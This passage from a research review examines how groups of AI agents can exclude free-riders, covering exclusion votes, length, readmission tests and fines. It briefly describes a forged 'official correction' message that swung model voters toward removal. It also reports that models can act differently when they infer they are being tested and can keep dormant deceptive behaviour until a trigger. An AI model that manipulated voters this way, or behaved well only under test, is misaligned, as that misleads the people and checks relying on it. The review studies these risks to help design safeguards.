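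Agents' errors may be less correlated when they vote on a plain record of contributions than when they answer hard questions, since there is less to get wrong. But copies of a model share its weaknesses. In an exploratory test, Rehm searched for a message that would change how Qwen 3.5 Flash voted on a removal. A fake official correction, which falsely claimed among other things that the agent facing removal had agreed to leave, raised votes for removal from 3 of 40 to 37 of 40. Anyone who found such a message could probably win over every voter running on that model.

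A group can limit the problem by counting one vote per operator instead of one per agent, which also stops an operator from gaining votes by starting more copies. That doesn't help when many operators use the same model. A better safeguard is to add a check that doesn't share the models' errors, such as a calculation from the contribution log or a human reviewer.

### When defectors have the majority

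Even independent voters protect contributors only while most of them want contributors to stay. In a group of sixteen with nine contributors and seven defectors, expelling a member takes eight votes, so the defectors are one short. If three contributors leave or are removed by mistake, it takes only seven votes from the remaining thirteen members, and the defectors can expel anyone.

Purely selfish defectors wouldn't usually want to expel contributors from a public-goods game, because they benefit from what contributors put in. They have a motive to expel them when the group divides a fixed supply, or when a contributor might report them to someone outside the group.

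A group with a bad custom can also exclude its most useful members. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen give an example with six players and two rounds. Each player earns 100 a round if everyone does what is best for the group, but only 25 if everyone follows an inferior custom. Without exclusion, all six choose the better action and each earn 200 over the two rounds. If the group excludes anyone who breaks the custom in the first round, a player who breaks it alone earns 40 and then loses 150 by being excluded, while a player who conforms earns 25 and then 100. All six can therefore end up conforming and earning 125 each.

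Voters enforce whatever standard they apply when they exclude an agent, so a designer should not leave the standard entirely to them. A platform could accept votes only against agents whose recorded contributions fall below a published minimum. This would prevent a majority of defectors from expelling an agent that meets the minimum, though they could still protect one another from expulsion.

### Choosing who decides

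When the platform can measure contributions reliably, an automatic rule has clear advantages over a vote. No agent has to pay for an exclusion or be willing to vote for it, and the platform can act up to the last round. Speed matters because a defector keeps what it has already taken. In the model from *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (2022), exclusion that comes too late in the game does not improve cooperation.

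An automatic rule can also have unintended effects. In one of Rehm's runs, five agents unanimously passed a conservation law after a test showed all of them staying. The law recalculated membership every round, and two rounds later it removed four of the five. Before adopting a rule, a designer should test it under conditions that might arise later as well as current ones.

An administrator, human or AI, can handle cases that a formula can't, such as an agent that adds many poor-quality entries to a knowledge base. The members may still have to supply the information. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen suggest adapting Banishment so that members inform a manager instead of voting. Informing takes very little effort, and it works if the members believe the manager will act.

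The administrator's own incentives then become the weak point. A platform that earns a fee from every agent may be slow to exclude a large customer. If the administrator is a language model, relying on its verdict is as risky as relying on a single vote, and asking several copies of it does little to reduce that risk.

Each agent can also refuse to deal with those it distrusts. This needs no central authority and suits dealings between two agents, but it relies on victims to warn others. Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, point out that a strategic victim may prefer to start shirking too instead of reporting what happened. Kamei and Putterman's participants mostly did report, but agents told to maximise their own scores may not.

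Refusing individually to deal with a defector works less well when agents share a pot, because an agent can't stop the defector from drawing on it and can refuse only by leaving. In computer simulations for *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation*, Nakamaru and Yokoyama (2014) let players check the reputations of a group's members before deciding whether to join. Cooperation never took hold when this choice was the players' only protection, because defectors joined too and nobody could keep them out.

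In these simulations, cooperation took hold when a candidate needed the acceptance of every existing member, but failed when one acceptance was enough. Giving every member a veto worked because everyone knew each player's true record and members judged candidates only by that record. Among agents that might be mistaken or spiteful, the same veto would let any member keep out any contributor.

For most groups of AI agents, the safest arrangement is probably to suspend an agent automatically when the log shows that it defected, then have someone outside the group review the suspension. Members can report defection and supply evidence, but the decision need not depend on how many copies agree. If the log can't capture what counts as contributing, the reviewer has to judge each case before the exclusion takes effect, which causes some delay.

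## Setting the length of exclusion and the terms of return

The experiments at Brown, in Bonn and elsewhere differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of exclusion length. Two later experiments varied only the length.

### One round or the rest of the game

*Ostracism* (Neuhofer, 2015) reports on ten-round games played in Vienna by 90 participants in groups of six. The endowment was 10 and the marginal return was 0.4. Each vote for exclusion cost 0.5, and an excluded player received 5 a round.

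| | No exclusion | Exclusion for one round | Permanent exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Average contribution (out of 10) | 5.9 | 7.2 | 8.0 |
| Votes cast | none | 119 | 26 |
| Exclusions | none | 16 | 2 |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 77% | 78% | 84% |

Earnings were higher with permanent exclusion, probably because groups hardly ever had to use it. Neuhofer had expected it to raise contributions but lower earnings, since a permanently excluded player can never contribute again.

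This evidence is thin because the comparison between the two lengths is based on eleven groups, and the difference in contributions narrowly missed the usual 5% significance threshold (p = 0.071). One of the four groups without exclusion was also unusually cooperative, and leaving it out lowers the average in the first column to 5.0.

In theory, the length of exclusion matters only if some members care enough about fairness to pay to vote. The lowest contributor is then at risk, so everyone tries not to be the lowest, and tries harder when exclusion is permanent. Kittel and Neuhofer note in *Long-and Short-term Exclusion in the Public Goods Game* that purely selfish players would never pay to vote, so the threat would have no effect at any length.

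### What people did when they came back

In *Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma*, Solda and Villeval (2020) studied how people behaved after returning from exclusion. Their 208 participants in Lyon played in groups of four for twenty rounds. The pot started each round with 20 units per active member, and each member could withdraw up to 20. Every unit left in the pot paid 0.4 to each member, so leaving a unit there was equivalent to contributing it. Two votes excluded a member, voting was free, and an excluded member received 10 a round. Exclusion lasted one round in some groups and three in others. In a third set of groups, voters chose between one and three rounds, and the middle choice applied.

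| | No exclusion | One round | Three rounds | Voters choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average left in the pot (out of 20) | 3.1 | 9.9 | 15.0 | 12.7 |
| Members newly excluded per round | none | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Average earnings, including excluded members | 21.9 | 21.6 | 22.6 | 22.5 |

Judging from the earnings, members were excluded about 22% of the time under the one-round rule and 23% under the three-round rule. Tripling the length of each exclusion added almost no time outside the group because groups excluded people less often. But none of the rules raised average earnings significantly.

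Relative to members who had stayed in, returning players cut their withdrawals by about 5 units after one round of exclusion and 6 after three. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, since groups tended to exclude players in rounds when those players had taken a lot.

When the length of exclusion was fixed, people returning after three rounds withdrew 4 units less than those returning after one, after controlling for their earlier behavior. When voters chose the length, people returning after three rounds withdrew 3.4 units more than those returning after one. Voters had given the longer exclusions to persistent free-riders, so the second result doesn't show that a long exclusion makes people behave worse.

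Some returning players took revenge. Solda and Villeval counted how many immediately voted to exclude every other active member:

| Length of exclusion | Fixed in advance | Chosen by voters |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 43% | 8% |
| Two rounds | not tested | 50% |
| Three rounds | 27% | 46% |

Solda and Villeval's explanation is that a one-round exclusion looks forgiving when voters could have chosen three rounds, but not when one round is the only option. Once they controlled for other factors, the results for the two fixed lengths did not differ significantly. They acknowledge that separating these effects would require randomly assigning the lengths, because the players who received the shorter exclusion may have been less inclined to take revenge to begin with.

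Baier and colleagues found similarly mixed results in a game where players could steal from one another and excluded members returned automatically after one round. Returning players stole less than before, but they cast an average of 1.57 votes for exclusion, compared with 0.93 among the other players. Exclusion also left a stigma, as each earlier exclusion raised the share of possible votes against a player by about 12 percentage points for the same amount of current theft.

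AI agents may be less vengeful than people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports almost no correlation (−0.13 to 0.12) between the fines an agent received and those it imposed in the next round of a simulated public-goods game. Nobody was excluded in that game, but if the result carries over to exclusion, fear of revenge is a weaker reason to keep exclusions short.

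Stigma seems more likely to carry over. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) tested six models in a survival game where checking a teammate's work cost a coin and relying on a wrong answer could be fatal. After a scripted teammate failed once in the first game, four of the six models checked more over the next ten games than when the teammate had never failed. Two failures in a row did more damage than two far apart. Claude Sonnet 4.6 directed 57% of its checks at the teammate that had failed when the failures were consecutive, and 24% when they were separate. An agent excluded for a run of defections may therefore return to partners who are still wary of cooperating with it.

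### The cost of mistakes

Neuhofer gives the example of a player who means to contribute 10 and types 1. The group gets this player back after a one-round exclusion, but with permanent exclusion it loses a good contributor because of a typing error.

Suppose a group wrongly excludes a contributor with probability f in each round the contributor plays, and exclusion lasts w rounds. On average the contributor plays 1/f rounds and then sits out w, so it spends this share of its time outside:

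f × w / (1 + f × w)

If a contributor has a 2% chance of being wrongly excluded in each round (f) and exclusion lasts 5 rounds (w), contributors spend about 9% of rounds excluded (0.1 / 1.1). If exclusion is permanent, a contributor has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of lasting 50 rounds, so about 64% of contributors are excluded by then without ever having defected.

Mistakes also weaken deterrence, because an agent that will probably be excluded anyway has less to lose by defecting. In the Brown game, each round outside a fully cooperating group costs 27. With δ again as the continuation probability and S = δ + δ² + … + δʷ, the expected loss from an exclusion is

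27 × S / (1 + f × S)

The divisor allows for the mistaken exclusions the agent would risk by staying. With δ at 0.99 and f at 2%, the two sides of the choice look like this:

| Length of exclusion | Expected loss | Chance of exclusion needed to deter | Contributor's time outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 26 | 31% | 2.0% |
| 2 rounds | 51 | 16% | 3.8% |
| 3 rounds | 75 | 11% | 5.7% |
| 5 rounds | 119 | 6.7% | 9.1% |
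| 10 rounds | 215 | 3.7% | 17% |
| 20 rounds | 358 | 2.2% | 29% |
| Permanent | 897 | 0.9% | 64% gone after 50 rounds |

The third column is the amount by which defecting must raise the chance of exclusion. A designer estimates how often the group excludes defectors, subtracts how often it excludes contributors, and picks the first row where the third column is below the difference. If the group excludes defectors 20% of the time and contributors 2%, the difference is 18 percentage points and two rounds are enough. If it excludes defectors only 10% of the time, the difference is 8 points and exclusion has to last five rounds. Both estimates will be rough, so adding a round or two is sensible. Where two rounds are already enough to deter defection, extending exclusion to twenty would keep contributors out for another quarter of the time.

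These figures make long exclusions look better than they are, because they leave out how the pot shrinks when other contributors are wrongly excluded. They also assume that mistakes are random. If the monitor keeps misreading one honest agent's logs, that agent bears most of the loss.

A group with a more accurate monitor can use longer exclusions. The total time contributors spend wrongly excluded depends on f × w, the rate of mistaken exclusions times the length of each one, so a group that makes a tenth as many mistakes can exclude agents for ten times as long without increasing that total.

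### Warnings, short exclusions and long ones

The shortest exclusion that deters defection does little to stop agents that don't respond to threats. If the group catches a persistent defector in 20% of the rounds it plays, a two-round exclusion keeps it out only 29% of the time, and it defects the rest of the time.

Reserving long exclusions for repeat offenders deals with this and harms contributors much less. If the third exclusion is permanent, and error rates are the same, 99.9% of persistent defectors reach it within 50 rounds of play, compared with about 8% of contributors. But mistakes add up, and about 76% of contributors have reached it after 200 rounds, so old offences have to lapse. If they lapse after 20 rounds of play, a persistent defector has about four offences on its record at any time, while a contributor has 0.4 on average. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) describes a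 similar "forgetting" mechanism, in which penalties rise with repeated violations but the count can fall over time.

A graduated rule usually starts with a warning. At Brown, players who received a few votes generally contributed more afterwards, but an agent may never read a warning or may forget it. A warning also leaves the first defection unpunished, so an agent that has only one task to do, or that can come back under a new name, has no reason to contribute. A single flag from an unreliable monitor justifies little more than a warning. To find out whether warnings work, a designer could withhold them from a random half of flagged agents and compare what the two halves contribute next.

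A short exclusion should require either a low contribution confirmed in the log or a second flag soon after the first. A long exclusion should require a pattern of low contributions and some sign that shorter exclusions did not change the behavior of the agent or its operator. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* suggests lengthening exclusion after repeated violations and when the evidence is stronger.

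The kind of fault also matters. *Deliberative Curation* separates broken agents from hostile ones by the pattern of their errors. Random mistakes such as duplicate submissions suggest a software bug, while a consistent bias suggests intent. A broken agent goes into quarantine, where its votes count for less and its contributions wait in a low-priority queue. It moves up the scale of penalties only if it is still broken when the quarantine ends. The protocol's simulation didn't test these sanctions, so nobody knows how well the distinction works.

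Two experiments have tried graduated penalties on language-model agents. In one, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), pairs of models ran competing firms that could profit by dividing a market between them. A monitoring program warned offenders, then fined them, then suspended them, and they could return through good behaviour or when a penalty expired. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%, with 90 runs under each rule. A written prohibition with no penalties made no reliable difference.

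*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested similar steps, ending in a three-round suspension, in a market of 18 agents. Honest agents earned 1,288 in total, compared with 1,209 when agents could only talk. Each rule was run only once, and the added defectors were programmed always to defect, so the penalties could contain those agents but not deter them. Both experiments combined fines with suspension, so neither shows how much graduated exclusion would achieve alone.

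### Returning after a repair

People who sit out a few rounds can think about why they were excluded. An AI agent that runs on the same model with the same instructions does not change, however long the exclusion lasts. Solda and Villeval saw returning players improve, but an agent that also has no memory of its exclusion has no obvious way to do so.

A platform can supply the memory by telling agents where they stand. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave each agent a notice every round stating its current status and how to regain good standing. *Deliberative Curation* lets agents and operators look up their standing, and notifies the operator when penalties become serious.

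While an agent is excluded, its operator can also rewrite its instructions, retrain it or replace the model, which no human group can do to a member. Return can then depend on whether someone has fixed the fault. An agent with a simple bug and an honest operator might be back in an hour, while one that nobody repairs stays out.

But if passing a test is the only condition, an operator can let its agent defect, restore the old instructions and have it readmitted at once. The operator then loses only what it spends on the test. A group that wants to deter operators as well as repair agents needs both a test and a minimum period of exclusion, set by the calculation above. It can waive the minimum when the evidence points to a malfunction that gained the operator nothing.

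### What a readmission test can show

The most useful test is to recreate the situation in which the agent defected and run it many times. If the agent defects again, the repair has failed.

Passing is weaker evidence, especially when the test is short. An agent that defects in 5% of rounds has a 36% chance of passing a 20-round test, and the test would need 59 rounds to reduce that chance to 5%. Programs can play test rounds with little computation, so a group can require thousands. As a rule of thumb, if an agent plays n rounds without defecting, its true defection rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence, or below 0.3% after a thousand rounds.

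That holds only if the agent behaves in the test as it does at work. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues review research in which models behaved differently when they inferred they were being tested, and other research in which deceptive behaviour survived safety training and stayed dormant until a trigger appeared. More test rounds don't help with either problem, because the agent may recognise every round as a test, or the trigger may be absent from all of them. An operator could also submit a well-behaved version and deploy another. A pass should therefore apply only to the exact model and instructions tested, and any change should require a new test.

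An agent has more trouble faking cooperation when it is observed in situations where it could gain by defecting. Neuhofer reports that in Charness and Yang's experiment, human groups could see how excluded members behaved elsewhere, and about 20% of those members won readmission by behaving better. A group of AI agents could similarly readmit an agent on probation, with a small share of the pot and close monitoring, and raise the share as the agent builds a record of cooperation. The amount it could gain by defecting has to grow too, because probation at low stakes can't show whether an agent that holds back from taking 1 unit would also hold back from taking 100.

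## Whether AI agents cooperate more when they can be excluded

Few researchers have tested whether the threat of exclusion deters language-model agents. The most direct test repeats, with AI agents, Feinberg and colleagues' human experiment on notes and exclusion. In the AI version, exclusion made almost no difference until the researchers prompted the agents to think about their own earnings.

### The human experiment repeated with GPT-4o

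In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) replaced the human participants with agents running on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. They ran five sessions of 24 agents each and kept the original three games. One game had only contributions, another added notes about past partners, and the third added both notes and a vote that could exclude an agent for one round, during which it earned nothing.

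Every agent had an invented biography. One was a charity director who believed in karma, and another was a ruthless corporate executive. Before each decision, an agent described its attitude to such games and predicted how the others would react to its next move. In some sessions, Cross and colleagues also asked which strategy would maximise long-term earnings and told the agent to focus selfishly on its own earnings. In others, they instead asked how the agent felt about the situation.

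The table shows average total contributions over six rounds, out of a possible 60:

| | Basic game | Notes only | Notes and exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 17.5 | 29.8 | 42.9 |
| Agents without an extra question | 27.4 | 35.5 | 36.7 |
| Agents asked about their earnings | 12.5 | 30.4 | 35.8 |
| Agents asked about their feelings | 29.1 | 36.8 | 34.6 |

Among agents asked about their earnings, exclusion raised contributions by 5.4 points compared with notes alone (t(119) = 7.30, p < 0.001). Among agents asked no extra question, the difference was 1.1 points and not statistically significant (F(1,119) = 1.55). Agents asked about their feelings contributed slightly less with exclusion than with notes alone.

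The earnings question cut contributions by 54% in the basic game and 14% with notes only, but by just 3% with exclusion. It made the agents more selfish, but the threat of exclusion gave selfish agents a reason to keep contributing.

The deterrence condition explains why. Suppose everyone contributes 6 of their 10 points, about the average under exclusion. With a marginal return of 0.5, each agent earns 16 points a round. An agent that holds back its 6 points gains 3, but loses 16 if the next group excludes it. A 19% chance of exclusion is enough to make contributing the better choice. An agent that is acting out a generous character contributes without doing this calculation, so the threat of exclusion has little effect on it.

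This suggests that exclusion is most useful when operators tell their agents to maximise earnings. If agents already contribute without the threat of exclusion, a designer should expect little improvement from adding it. Even among agents asked about their earnings, exclusion added less than half of the 13 points it added among people.

The result is less certain than its p-value suggests. The statistical test treats 120 agents as independent, but agents in the same session affected one another, and there were only five sessions. Cross and colleagues also tried several sets of questions to find one that reproduced the human results, so the match with people is weaker evidence than if they had chosen the questions in advance. GPT-4o's training data may have included descriptions of the human experiment, although the model did not reproduce the human pattern under most of the prompts.

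In the earnings question, besides being given a goal, the agent was also asked whether it should become more or less cooperative "given the condition you are in", and what the most successful players had done. An agent told only to maximise its score might not think about the exclusion rule.

In the game with exclusion, Cross and colleagues then let the agents that were asked about their earnings talk openly before each round. Average contributions rose from 35.8 to 38.2, with the largest gain in the first round, when the agents had no shared history to help them coordinate.

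### Agents that drop their partners

Agents that deal with one another in pairs don't need a vote to exclude a defector, because each can stop dealing with it. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built a system called RepuNet that lets agents do this. They ran it with groups of 20 agents using GPT-4o mini. After each encounter, an agent wrote an assessment of its partner, scored the partner from −1 to 1, and decided whether to keep the partner for future rounds. It could also gossip about the partner to other agents.

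The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, an energy-saving scheme that they could decline to join, and an investment game in which one side could break an agreement. Ren and colleagues measured cooperation in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Without reputation records | 46% | 29% | 26% |
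| Without either | 9% | 19% | 17% |

These effects are large, but they reflect the value of the records more than that of exclusion. Agents without the system still formed networks, so Ren and colleagues did not compare agents that could drop partners with otherwise identical agents that could not. Each agent in the full system also kept a description of how others probably saw it, which may have encouraged it to behave well even if no agent had been dropped.

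About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving scheme was positive, whereas people in the original notes experiment wrote mostly about low contributors. That may be why removing gossip did so little harm. A group that relies on agents to warn strangers about defectors should check that the agents do so.

A smaller experiment let agents drop partners, but they seem to have done so sparingly. Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025), in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, ran groups of eight agents for sixteen rounds on four small open models: Mistral, Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Phi-3. A cooperating agent paid 5 cents for each of its partners, and each partner received 10. An agent had to cooperate with all its partners or none, so dropping a defector was the only way to stop paying for it while still cooperating with the others.

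After each round, a program picked one existing or potential partner for each agent, and the agent decided whether to keep, drop or add that partner. In groups that mixed all four models, Mistral cooperated at least 94% of the time, while Phi-3 cooperated 28% to 37% of the time, depending on the starting network.

Yet the agents ended up with more partners than they started with. In the densest network, the average rose from 6.25 to 6.5 out of a possible 7. Only two of the 28 possible links were missing, so even the two Phi-3 agents must have kept nearly all of their partners. The other two networks started with fewer links and also gained some. Isolating defectors therefore can't explain much of the high cooperation in these groups.

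Fardnia and colleagues also varied the agents' instructions. Agents without a stated goal cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 89% for those told to maximise their own wealth and 93% for those told to maximise everyone's. Selfish agents might cooperate to keep their partners, as the results from GPT-4o suggest. But having any stated goal may also help a small model understand the game, and nobody can tell these explanations apart without a version in which agents could not drop partners.

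### Agents that learn from being avoided

Before language models, researchers studied partner choice with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn more reward. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) put such programs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where each program could see what potential partners had done before. Defecting earned more immediately but could put off future partners, so cooperating could attract partners and earn more later, despite the risk of being exploited.

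When other agents avoid a learning agent that defects, its reward falls and training makes it less likely to defect, even if nobody explains the threat to it. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) proves that partner choice promotes cooperation among learning agents under two established rules for choosing partners. However, cooperation can emerge from a population that mostly defects only if its members differ from one another, because switching between identical defectors changes nothing.

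Partner choice can also help exploiters. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026), longer records of past moves let learning agents pick out cooperators and avoid agents that would retaliate, and behaviour took longer to settle. Other agents rarely chose defectors, but defectors could still play against partners they chose themselves. To exclude a defector, agents therefore need to be able to refuse its approaches as well as choose other partners.

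### What fines do to language-model agents

The evidence on whether fines reliably make AI agents cooperate is mixed, partly because few of the experiments compare the same game with and without fines. If fines did work reliably, a designer who could collect them would have less need for exclusion.

The public-goods experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let every agent choose between two groups at the start of each round. In one group, members could fine or reward one another after contributing, and in the other they could do neither. Some of the models were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Free-riding here means contributing 5 tokens or fewer out of 20:

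| Model | Average contribution | Time spent in the group with fines | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.6 | 70% | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 7% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 48% | 51% |
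| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |

The last five rows are reasoning models. Fines may still deter them, since o1-mini spent most of its time in the group where nobody could fine it. In one explanation of its choice, it wrote that contributing nothing was best because that group had no way to enforce cooperation. We would expect this from an agent that responds to the threat of a fine by avoiding it. The medium-reasoning version of o3-mini always chose the group with fines and never free-rode.

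The agents could have fined free-riders enough to deter them. In a group of seven, a complete free-rider gained about 15.4 tokens by keeping its endowment. Each token spent on a fine removed 3, so the free-rider would have lost 18 if the other six members had each spent one. Each member had 20 tokens to spend on sanctions. But every model used rewards more than fines, and GPT-4o imposed almost no fines. People in a similar experiment imposed about 1.7 fines for every reward.

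*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* compares games with and without fines. Its author, Teo, used six open Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). In the human experiments Teo cites, fines raised final-round contributions from about 3 tokens to 15. In the Qwen groups, final-round contributions were 0.3 to 2.3 tokens lower with fines, depending on model size.

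Fines may have failed to raise contributions partly because they were misdirected. Models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters fined high contributors more heavily than low ones, and two of the three did so from the first round. The largest model tended to fine low contributors, but fines did not increase its contributions either.

A simpler explanation for the lack of deterrence is that the prompt asking agents how much to contribute described the endowment, the pot and the number of rounds, but not the fines. Agents learned from a separate prompt, after contributing, that they could fine others. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how agents respond to a threat they know about when they decide. It does suggest that adding a sanction without describing it in the contribution prompt may achieve nothing.

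Fines from a manager look more effective, at least in mixed groups. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of five agents, with one acting as a manager who could fine or reward the others. The study tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus, and counted any contribution above zero as cooperation.

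Grok's cooperation rose from 16% without a manager to 100% with one. But the agents with a manager could also send messages, and messages alone raised Grok's cooperation to 95%. Qwen Plus cooperated 62% of the time with messages alone and 56% to 76% with a manager, depending on how the manager was chosen.

The groups that combined five of the six models offer a cleaner comparison because all of them could communicate. With an elected manager, cooperation was at least 99% in every combination. Without one, it fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in each combination that included Qwen, and by only half a point in the one that didn't. In groups with both Qwen and Grok but no manager, the two drifted towards contributing nothing. But a single Qwen agent playing with four Claude agents cooperated 99.5% of the time, even without a manager.

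It isn't clear how much of the manager's effect came from fines, because managers could also give rewards and had to win elections. Results also varied between experiments. Gemini cooperated 96% of the time in one set of games without messages or a manager, and 55.5% in another.

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) studied agents fishing from a shared lake. Agents could pay to fine one another, see how well others were doing, and vote each round on a group norm written in ordinary language. They were not told exactly how their choices affected their earnings.

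When Gupta and colleagues turned off fines among simple rule-based programs, the programs overfished and depleted the lake faster. They did not repeat that test with language models. Instead, they removed the group norm, the information about other agents' success, or both:

| Language-model groups that kept | Average rounds survived, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| The group norm only | 27.1 |
| Information about others' success only | 17.6 |
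| Neither | 16.2 |

The groups with neither could still fine one another, so fines did not make up for the lack of a shared standard. An exclusion rule might have the same problem if nobody tells the agents what counts as contributing enough.

This simulation could not have shown a benefit from removing overfishers, because a group counts as failed as soon as it loses a member. An agent starves and leaves the game when its wealth falls below zero, so a group that fined a persistent overfisher into starvation would count as a failure even if the remaining agents then managed the lake well.

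In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), the strategy that took over depended on the size of the fine. Defectors took over by the second iteration when the language model chose the fines, but a cooperative strategy took over when the researchers set the fine at 6 and the cost of imposing it at 1. However, each agent followed an assigned strategy, so the experiment tests which strategies earn more under a given fine and provides little evidence of how a language model would respond to the threat of one.

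### Exclusion and fines in the same market

In one experiment with language-model agents, Ng and Shen tested both exclusion and fines in the marketplace described earlier, where all the agents ran on DeepSeek-V3. Each of the 18 agents could produce one of three goods but benefited only from consuming the other two, so it had to trade. After agreeing to a trade, an agent could take its partner's goods without delivering its own. Ng and Shen prompted every agent to maximise its own benefit and told it that it had no obligation to cooperate.

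The market ran for 200 rounds under each rule. There were no programmed defectors in the first 50 rounds, but by the last 50 they made up 16 of the 34 agents. The table gives the average benefit per honest agent, meaning any agent that wasn't a programmed defector, added up over the rounds:

| Rule | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can cut links, with public reputation scores | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
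| Automatic warnings and fines, then suspension | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Public reputation scores only | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator, who can fine | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Agents can fine one another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Agents that could cut links did nearly twice as well as agents that could fine one another. As defectors arrived, the benefit barely fell for agents that could cut links, but it fell by 11% for agents that could only send messages and by 15% for those that could fine one another.

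The 12% advantage over messages alone is much less certain, because Ng and Shen ran each rule only once. In a separate test of a mediator, they changed the programmed defectors into deliberate saboteurs, and the benefit to honest agents rose by 14%. They suggest that the inept saboteurs helped the market by making extra trades. Results could also vary this much from run to run, in which case the 12% advantage may be due to chance.

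Even agents given only messaging could refuse to trade with a defector, and they had a record of every partner's past defections, so individual exclusion was possible under every rule. Cutting links also let agents replace bad partners with new ones, using public scores to choose them. The scores did not help on their own, but they may have made the new links more valuable.

When agents could fine one another, honest agents did 41% worse than with messages only, even before the first programmed defector arrived. Ng and Shen explain the poor result for fines by saying that agents left others to pay for imposing them. That can't be the whole explanation, because if nobody had paid to fine anyone, honest agents should have done about as well as with messages only. Agents must have lost a lot by fining one another, or the threat of fines must have discouraged useful trade.

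The market results therefore give some reason to prefer cutting links over letting agents fine one another. They are weaker evidence against fines in general, because automatic fines backed by suspension did almost as well as cutting links. They also don't show whether cutting links would work better than fines for a shared pot, where agents can't stop a defector from benefiting just by refusing to trade with it.

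### Why the results disagree

The same model can behave very differently depending on the choices and instructions that researchers give it. GPT-4o hardly ever fined anyone in the public-goods game with two groups. In another experiment by Cross and colleagues, GPT-4o agents watched a player refuse to share money and could pay $2 to take $6 from that player. About 65% paid when others would learn of it, and 49% when nobody would. When the agents had no invented biographies, all of them paid. In this experiment, the agents could not reward anyone, and their prompt presented them with a single selfish player.

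Cooperation also varies between models, but reasoning models don't always defect. In Gupta and colleagues' fishing simulation, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 sustained the lake's fish stock longest when fish were plentiful, often reaching the 50-round limit. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 usually lasted about 30 rounds. An agent that empties the lake soon goes hungry, whereas a free-rider in a one-round public-goods game always earns more by keeping its tokens. A model that reasons about its own interests can therefore conserve fish in the first game and free-ride in the second.

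Small models may not adjust to other players enough for any threat to work. Teo told Qwen agents what the others would contribute and measured how the agents' own contributions changed. For each extra token the others gave, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave 0.1 to 0.2 tokens more. The 32-billion-parameter model gave 0.5 to 0.7 more, about the same as people who contribute when others do.

Models' responses to the expected length of the game show a similar pattern. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the prompt gave an 80% chance of another round than when it specified ten rounds. Smaller models' contributions did not differ between the two prompts. Yet even the largest model almost never cut its contribution when told it was the last round. Teo contrasts this with Affonso's benchmark of 25 models, in which more capable models did defect in the last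 round.

All of these experiments used models much weaker than the best now available. If stronger models are better at working out which choice earns them the most, exclusion should deter them more reliably when the expected loss is large enough, but they should also defect more readily when the loss is too small or the game is about to end. The GPT-4o results suggest this, but nobody has tested it by running the same exclusion game on weaker and stronger models.

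Finally, the experiments differ in how agents could learn about a sanction. People at Brown expelled fewer members the second time they played, having seen what happened the first time. A reinforcement-learning agent changes through repeated losses, so it may have to be excluded many times before it cooperates. The language models in these experiments did not change between rounds, so those agents could learn only from their prompts. Exclusion can deter such an agent only if the prompt it reads when deciding what to contribute includes the rule and the agent's current standing under it.

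## Fines that can reach an AI agent

An AI agent cannot own anything, so no court can fine it. But a fine only needs some money that the agent's defection puts at risk, and that money can belong to somebody else. There are at least five ways to attach such a loss to what an agent does:

| Route | Who bears the loss | How soon | Who must be able to enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit that a defector forfeits | Whoever paid it, usually the operator | As soon as the platform confirms the defection | The platform or program that holds the deposit |
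| Payment account that the agent controls | The account's legal owner | At once, if the money is still there | A payment provider or platform with the right to debit the account |
| Contract that moves payoffs between agents | The agent that breaks it, or its operator | When the round's payoffs are settled | A program or intermediary that sees every move and controls the payoffs |
| Deduction from a training reward | Later versions of the agent | After further training | The developer |
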